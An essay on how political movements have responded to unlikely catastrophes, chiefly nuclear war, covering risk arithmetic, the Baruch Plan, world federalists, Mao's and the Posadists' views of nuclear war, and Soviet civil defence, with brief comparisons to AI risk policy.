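# How political movements have dealt with unlikely catastrophes, from nuclear war to AI

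## What it means for a political movement to plan for an unlikely catastrophe

A political movement is a group of people organised to change or hold public power over time. It can be a party, a campaign or a looser ideological current, in or out of government. Most movements deal with conditions people already live under, such as low wages or foreign rule, but some have also had to decide what to do about catastrophes that had never happened and might never happen. Nuclear war is the main historical case. After 1945, communist parties, Western governments and peace campaigns all took positions on it, and several states spent decades building protection against it. Reactor accidents, pandemics and asteroid strikes have posed a similar problem. Since 2023, a few parties and campaigns have also taken up catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause mass death or a permanent loss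 of human control.

A low-probability catastrophe is an event that people judge unlikely in any one year but that would kill a large share of a population or destroy a society. To compare it with ordinary dangers, analysts use expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If a war has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting in any given year and would kill 100 million people, its expected loss is 0.001 × 100,000,000, or 100,000 deaths a year. By this measure, the war deserves as much effort as a disease that kills 100,000 people every year.

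The two are very different politically, though, because the disease kills people every year and the war doesn't happen at all in most centuries. A politician has a 99.6 percent chance of serving a four-year term without the war happening, and a country that prepared for fifty years would have about a 95 percent chance of never using what it had built.

Small yearly chances also add up. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1 percent yearly chance over 50 years, 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605, which leaves about a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman applies the same calculation to an expected lifetime of 85 years and finds that a child born today would be more likely than not to experience a nuclear war.

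Hellman, a Stanford engineer, assumes that the yearly chance of catastrophe stays the same because nobody knows when the dangerous periods will come, but he also estimates that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis carried more than 10 percent of all the risk of the past 66 years. If the yearly chance started at 1 percent and halved every decade, the total over all future time would never pass about 18 percent. So a movement that wants to survive the long run has to keep lowering the yearly chance, not just hold it at a level that sounds small.

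### Four responses

Prevention is action meant to make the catastrophe less likely, such as a treaty or a hotline between capitals. Preparation is action meant to reduce the harm if it happens anyway. Both are meant to reduce the expected loss. Preparation can focus on vital systems as well as people. According to Limn, American experts in the mid-1950s came to agree that the country should study, before any war, how vulnerable its energy networks and other vital systems were. A government can prepare to save its citizens, its industry or itself, but these aims compete for money.

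Some movements have done neither. They either dismissed the risk, which amounts to treating the expected loss as zero, or fitted the catastrophe into an ideology as inevitable or even useful. If a war is bound to come, trying to lower its probability is pointless, and if it will clear the way for a better society, the deaths are no longer simply a loss. This second response is easy to confuse with preparation, because a movement that expects a war and thinks it can win may dig many shelters.

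The standard objection to preparation is moral hazard, the idea that protecting people from a disaster makes their leaders more willing to risk it. If so, a shelter programme reduces the harm from a war but makes war more likely, and could cause more deaths than it prevents.

The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Denounce Plans for Shelters* (1961) reported that four groups of American professors made this argument in November 1961, saying that shelters create "a false sense of security". Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much shelters would reduce deaths and how much they would raise the chance of war. In the example above, shelters that halved the deaths would still reduce the expected loss unless they more than doubled the yearly chance of war. The objection can also serve different political sides. James Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, raises the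 same worry about cutting nuclear arsenals, which might make a war smaller but more likely. Anyone who uses the argument against shelters ought to explain why it does not also count against disarmament.

### How likely is a nuclear war?

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a nuclear war the way an insurer measures the chance of a house fire. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, against a country that did not know the weapons existed, and only a handful of crises since then have come close to a repeat. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes that forecasters therefore lack the data they would normally use to check and correct themselves. It cites eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 percent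 down to 0.000000005 percent. There is no frequency record for an AI catastrophe either, and estimates of its likelihood are just as disputed.

Many of the people who planned for nuclear war would not have called its probability low. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022), an unofficial compilation signed only with initials, gathers public estimates from American government and defence research. These are 10 percent a year at the start of the Cold War, 0.5 to 2 percent in the 1960s and 1970s, and about 0.1 percent in the 1980s. The exact values deserve caution, because the compilation is a secondary source and some of the figures are its compiler's own conversions. At 10 percent a year, the world had about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without a nuclear war, so anyone who believed that figure would have seen a shelter as an ordinary precaution.

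Scouras compares the estimates of two men who managed the Cuban missile crisis together but disagreed about how dangerous it had been. President Kennedy said soon afterwards that he had put the odds of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. Twenty-six years after the crisis, McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the chance of escalation at no more than 1 in 100.

One way around the missing data is to break the catastrophe into steps, some of which have already happened. Hellman gives the example of the Concorde airliner, which had a perfect safety record before its one fatal crash in 2000. Its tyres had failed far more often than those of other airliners, and more than 10 percent of those failures had punctured a fuel tank, so half of the steps that led to the crash had already happened on earlier flights.

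Hellman first estimated the risk of nuclear war from crises over Cuba alone. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) puts the rate of events that could start such a crisis at 6 percent a year, the share of them that become major crises at 33 percent, and the chance that a major crisis ends in the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 to 1 percent chance per year that a nuclear weapon is used. For a full-scale war Hellman gave a lower range, 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, and noted that it covered only one way deterrence could fail. In his later chapter, which draws on a longer list of near misses, he puts the risk at around 1 percent a year.

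This method relies on history for its early steps and mostly on judgement for its later ones. To estimate how often a commander would risk a fight with Russian troops, for instance, Hellman uses a 1999 dispute between two NATO generals at Pristina airport. One was willing and the other refused, so Hellman starts from 50 percent. He presents this as a rough first guess, which seems a fair description.

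His reply to people who think the whole exercise hopeless, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is that the risk can at least be bounded. One percent a day is plainly too high, because war would then be almost certain within a year. One in a million a year is too low, he argues, because it would mean that deterrence could work for about a million years. I̶n̶

 support of the upper bound there are decades of peace between nuclear-armed states. The lower bound rests on a feeling about how long deterrence can last, which is the very thing in dispute.

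The other main method is to ask many people and report the spread. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear policy experts, "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public to estimate the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The last two columns below convert the medians, assuming a constant yearly chance over about 21 years and a death toll of exactly 10 million, the lowest the question allows.

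| Group | Respondents | Median chance by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Yearly equivalent | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% | about 0.24% | about 24,000 |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | about 0.05% | about 5,000 |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% | about 0.5% | about 50,000 |

The experts behind these medians disagreed widely. A quarter of them said 1 percent or less, and another quarter said 18.5 percent or more. When Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists in 2005 about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Scouras observes that most of them must have been wrong, whatever the true chance was. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined several kinds of evidence and estimated the chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1 percent a year,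 and of one between the United States and Russia at about 0.38 percent.

These figures describe different events, so they cannot simply be averaged. For a very large war, the central estimates mostly fall between about 0.05 and 1 percent a year. Over an 85-year life, that is a cumulative risk of about 4 percent at the bottom of the range and about 57 percent at the top. "Low-probability" therefore fairly describes the risk in a single year, but at the upper end it is misleading for a lifetime.

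*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that very small calculated probabilities have another weakness, because an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation gives one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the true probability would be one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. The argument applies to any very low official figure, including the calculated odds of a reactor accident.

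The harm is uncertain as well. Scouras notes that American weapons research concentrated on blast and similar effects, because military planners needed to know which targets they would destroy. Researchers understand much less about fire, the collapse of power and water systems, or nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. He concludes that we can at best set a lower bound on the damage.

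### In power and outside it

A movement in government can tax, conscript labour, write shelters into the building code and sign treaties. It also has access to intelligence that others do not, and acts on it. The Carnegie Endowment recounts the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 American intelligence put the chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. This fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

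A movement outside government can only make demands, refuse to cooperate or organise its own members. In 1961, for example, about 200 professors in the Boston area published a letter urging President Kennedy to scrap his plans for fallout shelters, and colleagues at Columbia raised money to reprint it.

That sort of pressure can still be valuable if it changes what a government does. Williams and colleagues asked about a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 percent but gave it only a 15 percent chance of adoption, rising to 25 percent if a nonprofit team had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted. Multiplying those medians gives a crude estimate of about 12,500 lives saved in expectation, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give about 1,200 lives, at more than $400,000 each,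 so the case for the campaign depends heavily on which group's estimates one believes.

Both kinds of movement also have reasons to misstate the danger. Scouras thinks nuclear war does not threaten human extinction, and he suspects that some campaigners say it does because they expect the claim to win more support for disarmament. A government is tempted to understate the danger when it wants the public calm and to exaggerate it when it wants a budget. A movement's public statements about the danger are therefore weak evidence of what its leaders believed, and their spending is often better evidence.

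An account of each case should therefore establish who acted and how likely they thought the event was, in private as well as in public. It should also cover what they built, what it cost, including what they gave up to pay for it, and whether any of it lasted after the fear that led to it had faded. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, the eleventh year is as dangerous as the first, and a shelter or treaty that disappears after ten quiet years gives no protection then.

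## The atomic scientists and the campaign for world government, 1945 to 1950

In June 1945, two months before the United States destroyed Hiroshima, seven scientists at a Chicago laboratory sent the government a secret memorandum about nuclear war. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, so they were among the few people who knew that such a war was possible. Their memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the weapon. It also considered how the United States could protect itself without an international agreement.

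The Franck Report argued that secrecy would fail within a few years because physicists abroad already knew the basic facts. Buying up the world's uranium would fail too, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some. A larger stockpile would not keep the country safe either, since an enemy could hide bombs in American cities and set them off at the same time.

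The only preparation left was to scatter the country's industry and people. The scientists calculated that within ten years an enemy with ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy 500 square miles or more. If no area of that size held so much industry that losing it would cripple the country, an attack would not be worthwhile. The scientists knew that dispersal would be drastic, and raised it mainly to show what the country would face if it failed to get an agreement.

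The Franck Report favored preventing a nuclear arms race through international control of uranium. An international board could ration the ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, but this would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, the board could allow production and account for every pound of uranium. The report also urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. It warned that if the United States used the bomb without warning, nobody would trust it to help abolish the weapon. The government did not take this advice.

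The scientists' main forecast was largely accurate. They predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said it would take twenty years. Secrecy rules kept scientists who disagreed with him from making their case.

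After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public. By the end of 1945 they had formed several groups, and about thirty scientists had gone to Washington to lobby. Much of their effort went into a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run American atomic energy. Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in August 1946. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thinks the scientists put far more effort into this fight that year than into American plans for international control.

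The Federation of American Scientists, one of the new groups, put together the essay collection *One World or None* in 1946. *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014) describes the essays. The radar pioneer Louis Ridenour called his "There Is No Defense", and the physicist Edward Condon warned that private groups might use atomic bombs. Not every contributor discussed world government, but Leo Szilard, who had first conceived the nuclear chain reaction and helped write the Franck Report, asked only whether it could come about without a third world war.

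Supporters of world government argued that no defence could stop every bomb and that other countries would soon have bombs of their own, so every country would live in fear of a surprise attack. They believed only an authority with power over states could prevent another world war, because ordinary treaties had not prevented the first two.

The weakest step in the argument is from an arms race to war. Franck and colleagues considered whether fear of retaliation would deter an attacker, but thought deterrence would be unreliable because a surprise attack could do so much damage. They did not foresee missiles on submarines, which can survive a first strike and hit back. Eight decades without a nuclear war are evidence against the view that one was certain, but much weaker evidence that the fear was unfounded, since even with a 1 percent risk each year, the chance of avoiding war for that long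 would have been about 45 percent.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee to study international control. Dean Acheson, his deputy, chaired it with David Lilienthal, who had run the government's Tennessee Valley Authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, did most of the drafting because few of the others knew how a bomb worked.

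The committee finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* in March. Its members saw little hope in a body that merely policed a promise to "outlaw" atomic weapons. If states ran their own plants, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for, and the secrecy around the plants would cause constant fear.

Under their plan, the United Nations would create an Atomic Development Authority, which would take over the world's uranium and thorium mines and refineries. Only the Authority could run "dangerous" plants, meaning those that could help make a bomb, and it would do its own weapons research so that nobody could get ahead of it. States could still run nuclear power stations, but the Authority would supply the fuel and license and inspect the stations.

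This would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would have been a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. The Authority would also have spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would have alerted the others before it had made any bombs, and they could have seized plants too.

The United States would hand over its information and plants in stages, and its bombs last. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document became known, admitted that this would probably end the American monopoly sooner, but the committee expected the monopoly to end anyway. The committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs and did not decide whether the United Nations should destroy the existing ones or keep them.

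The plan also relied on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. The plan acknowledged that a determined state could remove the added material. Groves and some scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical, and it never worked well enough to separate peaceful uses from military ones.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. Under the version he took to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, private companies would handle mining and refining, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto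 in atomic matters. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game. He said the Soviet Union held two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. If the Americans stopped then, they would still have the bombs and would know much more about Soviet targets.

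Baruch spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, which probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war against it whatever the Council did.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, so the United States would disarm before any system of control had proved effective. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think the Soviet government never expected the Americans to accept.

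In December 1946, the commission voted ten to none for the Baruch Plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a veto. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

The Soviet refusal also allowed people to use the scientists' argument to justify force, which most of the scientists had not intended. If only international control could prevent a catastrophic war, and one state would not accept it, force could look like the safer choice. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a supporter of world government, wanted the United States to threaten war. One listener recalled him calling for an attack before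 the Soviet Union had the bomb.

### The world federalists

While the diplomats negotiated, a larger movement was campaigning for a world federation. It wanted a government with limited powers but strong enough to prevent war, whose laws would bind individuals as well as states. Its American members often compared the plan to the Constitution of 1787, which had turned a loose league of states into a country. People had proposed world federation before the atomic bomb existed, but the bombing of Hiroshima made it seem urgent.

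Five groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists. Yoder's *The United World Federalists* puts the groups' combined membership at about 18,000 when they merged, and the new organisation's at 45,000 in 720 chapters by 1949. Baratta's *The Politics of World Federation* (2004) gives a peak membership of 47,000, and counts 151,000 members of federalist organisations in 22 countries in 1950.

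The movement's support went well beyond its membership. In 1948 Connecticut voters backed its position in a referendum by 130,548 to 11,467, or about 92 percent. A poll that year found 63 percent of Americans in favor of turning the United Nations into a strong federation. But poll results depended heavily on what pollsters asked. In October 1945, they had found only 17 percent support for international control through the Security Council, while 67 percent wanted the major countries to agree never to use the bomb.

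In June 1949, members of Congress introduced House Concurrent Resolution 64, which would have made it a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy to develop the United Nations into a world federation. Wofford and Daley count 91 sponsors in the House and 21 in the Senate, including future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. Baratta counts 111 in the House. The sponsors therefore made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the House. Committees held hearings in 1949 and 1950, but Congress never adopted the resolution.

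More than half of the state legislatures passed resolutions for some form of world federation between 1941 and 1951. By March 1950, six had also asked Congress for a constitutional amendment that would let the country join one, according to The Harvard Crimson's *World Federalists Support State Bill*. At the Massachusetts hearing the newspaper covered, a group of Marine veterans called the federalists traitors.

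State legislatures soon began to withdraw their support for world government. Maryland's legislature endorsed world federation in 1943 and passed another resolution in 1949, but repealed both in 1951 (Maryland State Archives, *House Joint Resolution 4*). In January 1953, a North Carolina state senator urged his colleagues to do the same. Connecticut's call for a world federal government stood for decades until the state House voted unanimously to withdraw it (Hartford Business Journal, *State House unanimously agrees*).

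None of these resolutions committed a state to spend money or give up power, so they were easy to pass and to repeal. They are therefore weak evidence of what legislators would have accepted if they had actually been offered a world government.

### Why the campaigns failed

Soviet security concerns probably explain most of the Baruch Plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of control. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. The United States and its allies also dominated the United Nations. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

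The American terms made the plan easier to refuse. By the middle of 1946, the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and many officials wanted to keep the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army. They overestimated the American arsenal. In January 1946, military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. The planners did not know how few there were because of tight secrecy.

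Zaidi and Dafoe think even a more generous offer would have failed, because the two governments' interests were too far apart. That seems right, though they acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side, including Stalin's intentions.

The Korean War began three and a half years after the vote of December 1946, so it can't explain that vote. The war better explains the federalists' decline, and Baratta gives it a chapter, but their growth may have been slowing before it began. Falk (1949), in *World Federalism in the Student Field*, reported in June 1949 that the student groups were growing more slowly, though he was writing for a rival socialist paper.

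Anticommunism had hurt the scientists earlier. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned the public towards secrecy and military control, and some scientists became less willing to campaign when they heard that Congress might investigate them. Later it also hurt the federalists. Yoder blames both McCarthyism, the hunt for supposed communists in American public life, and the federalists' response to it. They tried to prove their patriotism and ended up defending the existing United Nations as a way to restrain the Soviet Union. Their first president, Cord Meyer, joined the CIA in 1951.

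Yoder may be right that the movement lost its purpose because of this. Still, a bolder movement would have faced the same obstacle as Baruch. A federation without the Soviet Union would have been an alliance against it, and American voters could not make the Soviets join.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe infer for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find the episode somewhat encouraging. A proposal that would normally sound extreme became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, because the weapon was so frightening and the war had discredited ordinary politics. They advise campaigners to build coalitions that include hard-headed officials, but to expect those officials to drop out when conditions change. Officials close to retirement may also be worth approaching, as Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his main appeal for international control just before he left office.

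They also want technical experts to learn politics. The atomic scientists wrote the best plan, but they had no effective answer to the spy scandal or to Baruch's appointment. Another lesson is to be wary of plans that depend on an unproven technical fix, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan depended on denaturing.

Some of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop most of it, more actors can afford to enter the field, and it is harder to check what a rival is doing. A state that can reliably retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Governments might also have to act before a visible disaster like Hiroshima. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers' interests were less opposed in 2021 than those of the United States and the Soviet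 Union were in 1946. They also warn that they studied a single case, and they put more weight on how people made decisions than on the final result.

Present-day advocates of AI agreements have drawn lessons from the plan's failure. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, takes it as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit everyone. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) favours partial, targeted enforcement over a single world monopoly. Governments eventually settled for something like that with nuclear technology in 1957, when they set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency.

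## The communist dispute over whether socialism could survive a nuclear war

Communist parties already had a theory of world war when the atomic bomb appeared. Lenin had set it out during the First World War in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*. He argued that the great capitalist powers had divided the whole world into colonies and markets, but their economies grew at different speeds, so within a decade the division no longer matched their strength. Under capitalism, only force could settle a new one. Wars would therefore recur for as long as imperialism lasted. Stalin restated the doctrine in 1952, the year before he died.

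Communists could accept this forecast partly because they had gained from both world wars. The first opened the way for the Russian Revolution, and after the second, communist governments took power across Eastern Europe and in China. The hydrogen bomb made it much harder to expect the same from a third. It would kill workers along with their employers and destroy the factories and cities that a socialist government hoped to take over. A Marxist therefore had to give up one of three beliefs: that the war was inevitable, as Lenin had argued, that it would destroy everything, or that history was heading for communism.

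### The Soviet revision

Georgy Malenkov, Stalin's successor as Soviet premier, said in March 1954 that a new world war fought with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation. At about the same time, a group of physicists that included Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, warned the leadership in a secret paper that a war with large numbers of hydrogen bombs could make the planet uninhabitable.

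Within weeks, Malenkov returned to the party's earlier position that a war would bring down capitalism. His rivals, including Khrushchev, still held the March statement against him when they removed him as premier in early 1955. They complained that it spread hopelessness. A party that expects a war to destroy everything has trouble explaining to its members why they should keep building socialism.

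At the party congress of February 1956, Khrushchev said that war was no longer inevitable. He argued that Lenin had been right about an age when imperialism covered the world, but that the socialist countries were now strong enough to deter an attack. Malenkov had changed the estimate of how much harm a war would do, while Khrushchev changed the estimate of how likely one was. Only Khrushchev's change became party doctrine at the time. It gave communist governments a reason to work to prevent war, but it did not settle whether socialism would survive if prevention failed.

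### Mao's speech in Moscow

Mao Zedong argued that socialism would survive a nuclear war in a speech in Moscow on 18 November 1957, before delegates from 68 communist and workers' parties. He estimated that a future war could kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or 900 million, and added that this was probably too low if the bombs really fell (Mao 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*). He called the prospect very frightening, but said "it would not be that bad even if it were a half". He said that half of humanity would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover in fifty or a hundred years. He said he had made the same argument to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, who took a gloomier view.

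People who quote this passage often leave out that Mao had just told the delegates the communist countries needed fifteen years of peace and should use every means to get them. He wanted time for China to make more steel. It was making 5.2 million tons a year and hoped to reach 40 million or more within fifteen years, which he thought would put it ahead of Britain. The Soviet Union was supposed to overtake the United States over the same period, and after that, in his view, nobody would dare to attack China or the Soviet Union.

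He then considered what would happen if the peace did not last, saying that "one must always take into account the worst-case scenario". He said the Chinese leadership had discussed this several times, since China had only grenades and relied on the Soviet Union for atomic bombs. If the imperialists forced a war on China, he said, it would stop its construction projects, fight, and resume building later.

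Mao wanted to prevent a war for at least fifteen years and assumed throughout the speech that the other side would start it, so the speech was not a call for war. China later acted on his advice to plan for the worst by moving industry inland and digging tunnels under its cities.

His reasoning about the worst case was poor, though. The Soviet Union would have been the main target, yet he didn't explain why a war that killed half of humanity would wipe out one social system and leave the other fit to run the world. The recovery is doubtful too. A population has to grow by about 1.4 percent a year to double in fifty years. Countries with working farms and clinics can do that, but the survivors of a nuclear war might have had neither.

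Mao may have been partly bluffing, because a country without atomic bombs has good reason to look unafraid of them. But he was talking to fellow communists, some of whom he thought were too impressed by American strength, and he may have been trying to embolden them as much as to deter the United States. Other revolutionaries made similar claims. In 1960 Che Guevara told a youth congress in Havana that Cubans would feel fulfilled even if their whole island disappeared, provided the delegates carried the revolution home.

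### The Soviet reply

Mao's confidence rested on Soviet rockets. The Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and put two satellites into orbit that autumn, and Mao said the West had fallen behind for good. *The 1957 Moscow Conference and the Sino-Soviet Dispute* (1961) argues that these successes sharpened the conflict between the Soviet and Chinese governments over strategy.

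Khrushchev drew more cautious conclusions from Soviet missiles than Mao did. He called 1957 a year of "outstanding victories", but not a turning point, as Mao had. Three days after Mao's speech, Khrushchev told a Brazilian newspaper that small wars could quickly grow into a world war. In March 1959 he told an East German audience that an instrument that could measure the two blocs' strength would show that both were strong enough.

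This disagreement mattered in local conflicts. Communists who thought the West was finished could push hard and expect it to back down. But if the West was still strong and small wars tended to spread, every such conflict carried some chance of nuclear war. A government could therefore agree with Mao that fifteen years of peace were desirable and still think his policies made that peace less likely.

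By 1963 the two parties were arguing in public. In an open letter that July, the Soviet Central Committee replied that an atomic bomb kills people regardless of class, so workers would die in huge numbers along with the capitalists. It also attacked the claim in Chinese articles that the victors could quickly build a higher civilisation on the ruins of imperialism. The Soviet position was now close to what Malenkov had said nine years earlier. The letter also had a political purpose, since the Soviet government was about to sign a treaty with the United States and Britain that banned most nuclear tests, and China opposed it. Still, the Soviet argument was better, because Mao's depended on the war doing much more damage to one side than to the other, and nobody had shown that it would.

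### The Posadists

A small group of Trotskyists went further than Mao. Trotskyists follow Leon Trotsky, the revolutionary whom Stalin drove into exile, and their main organisation was the Fourth International, founded in 1938. In *Posadism*, Berch interviewed A. M. Gittlitz, who has written a history of the group, about where its ideas came from. Before the Second World War, Trotsky had reasoned that if the First World War had produced a revolution, a worse war would produce a bigger one. After 1945, many of his followers expected capitalist countries, as their system collapsed, to launch a nuclear war on the Soviet Union and its allies, and socialism to follow the war. Most of them gave up this idea between 1955 and 1959.

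Homero Cristalli, an Argentine union organiser and former professional footballer who used the pen name J. Posadas, ran the Fourth International's Latin American Bureau. Poy (2021) recounts in *A.M. Gittlitz I Want to Believe. Posadism, UFOs, and Apocalypse Communism* that he broke away in April 1962 and set up his own Fourth International. It had small sections in Latin America and Europe.

Posadas taught that atomic war was inevitable. He admitted that it would destroy enormous wealth and knowledge, but thought communist consciousness would spread quickly and the world would recover within a few years. Joseph Hansen, a former secretary to Trotsky and an opponent of Posadas, said Posadas's group wanted the Soviet Union to strike first. Luciano Dondero, a former Italian member, remembered Posadas wanting the war to start as soon as possible.

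Someone who is certain that a war will come gains from delay only if his own side is growing stronger faster than the enemy. Otherwise, he may prefer to choose the moment himself. Mao thought his side was growing stronger, so he wanted to wait. Bertrand Russell, in the opposite camp, made a similar calculation when he wanted to threaten the Soviet Union early.

The Posadists expected most large cities to burn in the atomic war, and they wrote a programme for revolutionaries during and after it. They told members to see to hygiene immediately, dispose of waste and purify water district by district, then find one another, rebuild the party and look for the international leadership, wherever that might be. The programme contained few other specifics and very little that would have helped members survive.

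The party asked far more of its members before the war. The leadership expected governments to round up revolutionaries first, so the party kept a secret duplicate organisation that was supposed to survive the arrests. New members went through a "cadre school". They pooled their resources and needed the party's approval to move home, change jobs or have children. Dave Douglass, who belonged to the British section, later wrote that he had expected to die either in the repression or under Soviet and Chinese bombs.

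The doctrine attracted some recruits because it made other communists look timid. According to Gittlitz, Posadas's envoys told young Europeans that he was the only leader unafraid to do what global communism required. Dondero was persuaded instead because he could not see how to be an active revolutionary while expecting a nuclear war, and Posadas at least told him he would have work to do afterwards.

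It is less clear how far the leaders' actions depended on the doctrine. In *A critical assessment of the former Latin American Bureau tendency*, Almeyra, Almeyra and Gilly (1977), all former members, list "imminent and inevitable war" among the reasons the Latin Americans gave for leaving in 1962, and call those reasons a sign of "theoretical barbarism". They also think the reasons were mostly a pretext, and that the split had more to do with a struggle over who would lead the International, in which the Europeans kept outvoting the Latin Americans by four to three. The movement they criticise had pushed several of them out, but they also admit their own part in it, which makes their account more credible.

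The Posadist movement never came near power. Its Spanish section, which worked underground during Franco's dictatorship, had at least thirty active members at the end of the 1960s. Fidel Castro denounced the Posadists in January 1966, after Posadas claimed that Castro had ordered Guevara's murder. In 1968 the Uruguayan police arrested the movement's leaders at a meeting outside Montevideo, and Posadas went into exile in Italy.

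Posadas still held this doctrine in 1972. In *Війна це не кінець світу* (Ukrainian for "War is not the end of the world"), he maintains that people were worried about atomic war but not afraid of it, and wanted to know how to face it. The full title calls the war an atomic "puddle". The movement faded after his death in 1981, and Poy says it barely exists today. Poy's review gives more weight to the cult around Posadas and to police repression than to the failed forecast, but a party that predicts an imminent war must also find it harder to keep its members with every year of peace.

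### What the Soviet Union built

The Posadists thought nuclear war was inevitable but prepared for it less than the Soviet government, which had officially given up that doctrine. They had a pamphlet and a secret membership structure, while the Soviet government spent decades building shelters and sped up the work in the late 1960s, more than ten years after Khrushchev's revision.

The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) describes a nationwide programme under military control, with more than 100,000 full-time staff. It prioritised the leadership, then essential workers, then everybody else. The CIA thought the shelters could probably hold virtually all of about 110,000 leaders. Only about 5,000 were party and government officials at the national and republic level. The rest were mostly regional and city officials, plus about 40,000 civil defence staff and 2,000 managers of key plants.

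Shelters at key plants could hold 12 percent of the workforce at one square metre per person, or 24 percent at half a square metre, and Soviet manuals allowed either. Planners did not intend to shelter every worker. If half of them left the city, there would be room for 24 to 48 percent of those who stayed. Shelters in the larger cities could hold 10 to 20 percent of all residents.

American intelligence agencies updated these estimates in the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986), a memorandum that drew on several more years of evidence.

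| | 1978 estimate | 1986 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | over 100,000 | about 150,000 |
| Leaders to protect | about 110,000 | about 179,000 |
| City dwellers with shelter | 10–20% | 11.2% |
| Yearly cost of the parts counted | 400 million rubles (1976) | 470 million rubles (1984) |
| Cost of the same parts in the United States | about $2 billion | about $4.5 billion |
| Casualties with little or no preparation | well over 100 million | at least 162 million |
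| Casualties with full evacuation and shelter | low tens of millions | at least 30 million |

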